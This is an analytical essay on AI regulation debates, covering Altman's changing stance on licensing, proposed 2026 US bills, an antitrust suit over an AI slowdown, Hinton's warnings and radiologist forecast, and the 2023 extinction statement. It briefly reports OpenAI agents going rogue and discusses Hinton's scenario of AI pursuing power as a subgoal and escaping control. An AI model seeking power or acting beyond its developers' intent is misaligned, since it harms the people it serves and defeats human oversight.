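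Altman was still arguing against mandatory approval in June 2026. TNW's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that he was willing to let the government examine models before release, but did not want it to have the power to block them. In July two of OpenAI's agents went rogue, and he told reporters at the Capitol that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

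| Date | What Altman or OpenAI wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | General-purpose models left out of the EU's high-risk category | TIME |
| May 2023 | A US agency to license models above a threshold | Digital Watch |
| March 2025 | Relief from state AI bills | Meyer |
| May 2025 | No required approval before release | thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* |
| June 2026 | Money for testing, still no required approval | TNW |
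| July 2026 | Legislation to slow AI development | Semafor |

By 2025 Altman was arguing against the kind of approval he had once proposed, although OpenAI had more strong competitors than in 2023, including Chinese companies that gave their models away. The simple version of the capture theory predicts the opposite, that he would push harder for licences as competition grew. After the 2025 hearing, thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and matching the mood in Washington, which fits the record better. That is still self-interest, though less strategic, and it is a reason not to assume that his support for any particular rule will last. By April 2026 some critics were making nearly the opposite charge from capture, calling OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026).

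### The bills and the lawsuit of 2026

Congress did not create the agency Altman described, so for more than three years there was no licensing regulator for OpenAI to capture. Congress is now considering similar ideas. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

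Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Altman's 2023 plan because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The whole regulatory capture argument applies to it, including the question of whether "advanced" might eventually cover much less capable models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably cost small developers less but also constrain large ones less.

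The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability favours large companies less than a licence does, since a developer whose models do no harm pays little. Its weakness is that a small company could cause far more damage than it could pay for. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would learn more than they could from outside. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to share its views.

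Opponents still use the competition argument from 2023. Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that overregulation was the biggest threat to a lively and competitive AI industry.

Companies that favour a slowdown now face a second accusation. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

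This is a charge of collusion, which American law treats very differently from lobbying. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies can generally ask the government for a rule without breaking antitrust law, even if their aim is to hurt competitors. Altman's 2023 testimony would probably have been protected whatever his motives. A private agreement to hold back products has no such protection, but the subscribers would have to prove that one existed, and similar public statements are fairly weak evidence of it.

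The risk of such suits still matters for safety, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may agree on.

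## How much the warnings of Hinton and other experts counted

### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton had worked at Google since 2013, when it paid $44 million for a small company he had started with two of his students, including Ilya Sutskever, later of OpenAI. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton, then 75, said a part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports his worries about the near future. He expected fake text and images to leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, and thought AI might take over more than the "drudge work" in people's jobs. He also found it hard to see how anyone could keep "bad actors" from misusing it.

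The reporter, Cade Metz, implied that Hinton had left Google to criticize it. Hinton corrected this on Twitter the same day, writing that Google had "acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduces the post. Fast Company Middle East quotes a fuller explanation that he gave to *MIT Technology Review*. He said he couldn't discuss AI safety freely "as long as I'm paid by Google", and he thought his praise for the company would also be more credible once he had left.

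Leaving Google was not much of a sacrifice for Hinton. His job was part-time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, and TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google* (2023) reports that he also thought it was time to retire. The resignation is therefore weak evidence for his warning, though it removed one reason to doubt what he said afterwards.

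### Why he changed his mind

Hinton's worry was recent. He told the *Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In March he had told CBS that general-purpose AI might take "20 years or less". He grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023). Ben's Bites quotes him as having "suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

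The main reason he gave that spring was that digital models can share what they learn in a way that brains can't. Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical copies of a model and gives each copy 1,000 different documents. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to reduce its errors on its own documents. The training software then averages these changes and applies the average to every copy:

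$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{\eta}{n}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n)$$

*W* is the set of weights and *n* is the number of copies. Each *g* is one copy's gradient, the direction in which its errors grow fastest, so the weights move the opposite way. The small number *η* sets the size of the step.

All the copies end up with the same new weights, so each has learned from a million documents after reading only 1,000. People who had each read 1,000 documents would have to explain them to one another in sentences, which carry at most a few hundred bits each. One update to a 13-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per weight, is 208 billion bits. Much of that is redundant, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but it is still enormous.

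Companies do train large models this way, and it helps explain how one model can answer questions on more subjects than any person can. But the averaging works well only if the copies stay identical or nearly identical. The chatbots of 2023 also did not change their weights during conversations, so the pooling happened only in training.

Hinton's warning also depended on what AI systems might try to do, because knowledge alone doesn't make a system dangerous. *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023) reports his fear that AI could begin to set itself objectives such as gaining power. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system that chooses its own intermediate steps might seek it whatever its developers had asked for. Hinton also pointed out that models pick up unexpected behaviour from their training data, and that people were starting to let models run code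 the models had written. In May 2023 this part of his warning was a prediction about systems that barely existed, so it was much less certain than the argument about copies. He thought only global regulation could stop the race between companies, but doubted that it would work, because countries can hide AI research more easily than nuclear weapons.

### Objections to Hinton on Hacker News

Hacker News users were still arguing about Hinton in September 2025, when someone submitted a *Financial Times* interview with him. The submission received only about 41 points, but its comments cover most of the objections people make to him.

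One user wanted a second opinion from a specialist in language models, because Hinton had supposedly admitted that he didn't understand how they work. Others pointed to his prizes, citations and former students in reply. Another user made the more useful point that helping to invent a technology doesn't make someone an expert on its economic effects. Hinton knows as much as almost anyone about how neural networks learn, which the argument about copies depends on, but he has no comparable knowledge of labour markets.

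A better objection is that progress may slow. Hinton had told the *Times* to compare the AI of 2023 with that of five years earlier and "propagate" the difference forwards. In another Hacker News discussion, a user argued that people see AI do 80 percent of a task and assume the rest will follow at the same speed, when the last 20 percent may be hard or impossible. The user gave the example of self-driving cars, which had been described as five years away for fifteen years. This was a fair warning about cars, but language models have kept improving quickly on Epoch AI's capability index.

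The complaints about motive were weaker. One user called Hinton a "poster boy" who repeats whatever opinion is popular, which is hard to reconcile with the decades he spent on neural networks when few researchers believed in them. Outside Hacker News, a TechPowerUp reader asked whether he had had no concerns 40 years ago. Hinton had already answered this by saying that until recently he had thought the danger was decades away.

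### The forecast about radiologists

Another user in the 2025 thread called Hinton a "clown" for saying that people should stop training radiologists, and pointed out that demand for them was higher than ever. The moderator, dang, objected to the name-calling and said the comment would have been fine without it.

Gans was there in 2016 when Hinton made the remark on stage with Bengio and Rich Sutton, another prominent AI researcher. Neither Bengio nor Sutton pushed back. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

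In 2024 a doctor writing in The New Republic described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with months-long backlogs at some centres. The doctor also knew people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. In 2025 a Hacker News user cited a *US News* ranking that put radiology seventh among the best-paying jobs. The ten years in Hinton's prediction ended in November 2026, and hospitals still need radiologists.

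Hinton conceded part of the mistake in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This account is a little generous to himself, because his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if AI can do the whole job. He has also changed his forecast and now expects AI and doctors to interpret most scans together.

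He gave a better explanation in another interview. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and spent the day interpreting scans. Many radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, and some carry out procedures guided by images.

He had also overlooked demand. If software cuts the time a radiologist needs for a scan from ten minutes to six, a hospital with the same number of scans needs 40 percent fewer hours of reading. But if faster reading leads doctors to order 70 percent more scans, the hospital needs 2 percent more hours than before.

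It is less clear how wrong he was about the technology. In 2023 a reader of the LessWrong forum post *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* thought he had been mostly right, because deep learning already beat the average radiologist on many tasks. In the 2025 Hacker News thread, a user who expected AI to become better at diagnosis said hospitals weren't yet using it widely because medicine adopts new tools slowly and the law treats a program's mistakes differently from a doctor's. The user also thought image analysis had advanced much less than language models, which counts against Hinton's technical forecast as well.

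The episode is a good reason to discount Hinton's forecasts about jobs and dates. It has less bearing on whether people can control AI systems smarter than themselves, which doesn't depend on how quickly hospitals buy software. He has also erred in the other direction, since language models improved sooner than he expected. He was right about neural networks, and perhaps he held that view with the same stubborn confidence.

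Hinton's advice should be judged separately from his forecasts, because a forecast can be plausible and the advice still reckless. The Decoder warned that the consequences for patients could have been severe if medicine had followed his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. Training one takes many years, so hospitals could not have quickly made up a shortage. In 2023 Hinton advised companies not to scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Following this advice would have delayed AI's benefits if AI turned out to be easy to control, but the consequences of ignoring it could be impossible to undo if it didn't. Someone who thinks Hinton is probably wrong could therefore still reasonably support some delay, depending on how long it lasts and how likely the danger is.

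A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested judging experts by their expertise, the difficulty of the task and their track record. Pilots do well on all three. Professional stock-pickers know far more than the public but do no better than chance. Hinton has the expertise and a mixed record, but his task is extraordinarily hard, because nobody has practised predicting how systems smarter than people will behave.

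### The extinction statement

By the end of May, many others had joined Hinton in warning about AI. Those who signed the statement of 30 May agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories that day, and Good Morning America's *AI experts warn technology poses ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) reported at least 350 the day after.

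The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature on the extinction statement by email or personal contact. The signers included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman, who had all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who had written the standard textbook on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

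Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but he publicly rejected the idea that AI threatened human survival. So anyone who wanted to defer to the leading figures in deep learning had to choose between them.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the signers did not describe the risks, estimate their severity or propose remedies. The organisers explained in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they had kept it brief to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Common knowledge means that the worried experts know about one another, and know that the others know too, which makes it easier to speak up.

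Fewer people would probably have signed a longer statement, but a single sentence reveals little about what each signer believed. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign. Even a 1 percent chance, in a world of eight billion people, means 80 million expected deaths.

Governments were starting to take the subject more seriously. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that the government was "looking very carefully at this". A few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at the notion of extinction from AI. The Biden administration's new research plan called for work on existential risk, but it came out shortly before the statement, so it can't have been a response to it.

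The extinction statement reached the front page of Hacker News. A reader reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that the first two comments called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the AI companies, and that this was the most common criticism. The first comments on Hacker News tend to be objections anyway. The reader also found much disagreement with the charge and some surprisingly good discussion.

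Another reader of that forum replied that most of the signatories were academics, for whom the accusation makes little sense. A licence for large AI models would not protect a philosophy professor from competition. Someone else passed on a different accusation, which does apply to professors. It was that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms that they contribute to and could help fix, while they can sign a statement about the distant future without changing anything.

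Nobody in that exchange offered evidence that concern about extinction reduces concern about anything else. The organisers had tried to prevent the problem by mentioning other "important and urgent risks" above the statement, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30* records that they did so again in their LinkedIn announcement. But the newspapers mostly printed the sentence about extinction. The charge is a plausible criticism of the statement's public effect, but it doesn't show that the signers were wrong.

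### Bootleggers and Baptists

On 6 June the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a reply of nearly 7,000 words in which he wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He used an idea from economics called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported the United States' 1920 ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. He expected the bootleggers to get the rules they wanted.

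This is a useful way to think about who might shape a law, but the signers are hard to sort. Hinton looks like a Baptist and Altman looks more like a bootlegger, but Altman was already warning about AI in 2015, years before OpenAI had anything to sell. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* points out that the company heads voluntarily classed their own product with smallpox and nuclear war. That is an odd way to advertise, although calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

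Andreessen also had a financial interest, since his firm invests in AI. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) argued that the free market should decide the technology's future. Leonhard (2023) lists several replies to Andreessen's essay, including one that accused him of asking readers to trust AI so that he could profit from his investment. If financial interest were enough to dismiss an argument, readers would have to dismiss Andreessen's as well as Altman's.

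Motive matters most when listeners can't check the reasons for a warning and have to rely on the person giving it. Bayes' rule shows how much:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{signs if the risk is serious})}{P(\text{signs if it is not})}$$

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. A company head who would gain from regulation might sign the extinction statement with a probability of 60 percent if the risk is serious and 50 percent if it isn't. That signature multiplies the odds by 1.2 and raises the reader's estimate to about 12 percent. For a professor with nothing to gain, the probabilities might be 40 and 10 percent. The professor's signature would multiply the original odds by 4 and raise the estimate to about 31 percent.

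These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a selfish motive makes a warning weaker evidence of danger without turning it into evidence against the danger. They also illustrate why signatures shouldn't simply be counted. Ten independent professors would multiply the odds by about a million, which is absurdly high because the real signers had read many of the same papers and influenced one another.

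Anyone can check the argument about copies without trusting Hinton. Andreessen also made an argument that readers could judge without knowing who he was. He thought the fear of AI deciding to kill people was a category error, because AI is not alive and has no wants of its own. However, Hinton's scenario requires only a system that pursues a task and picks harmful steps along the way, and such a system need not be alive.

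Hacker News users were still accusing AI companies of seeking regulatory capture in June 2026, when yjp20 submitted *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Dario Amodei. Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing of models above a computation threshold for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. One user called the proposal "predictable" and accused the leading company of using the state to hold back its competitors, but did not address whether the risks were real.
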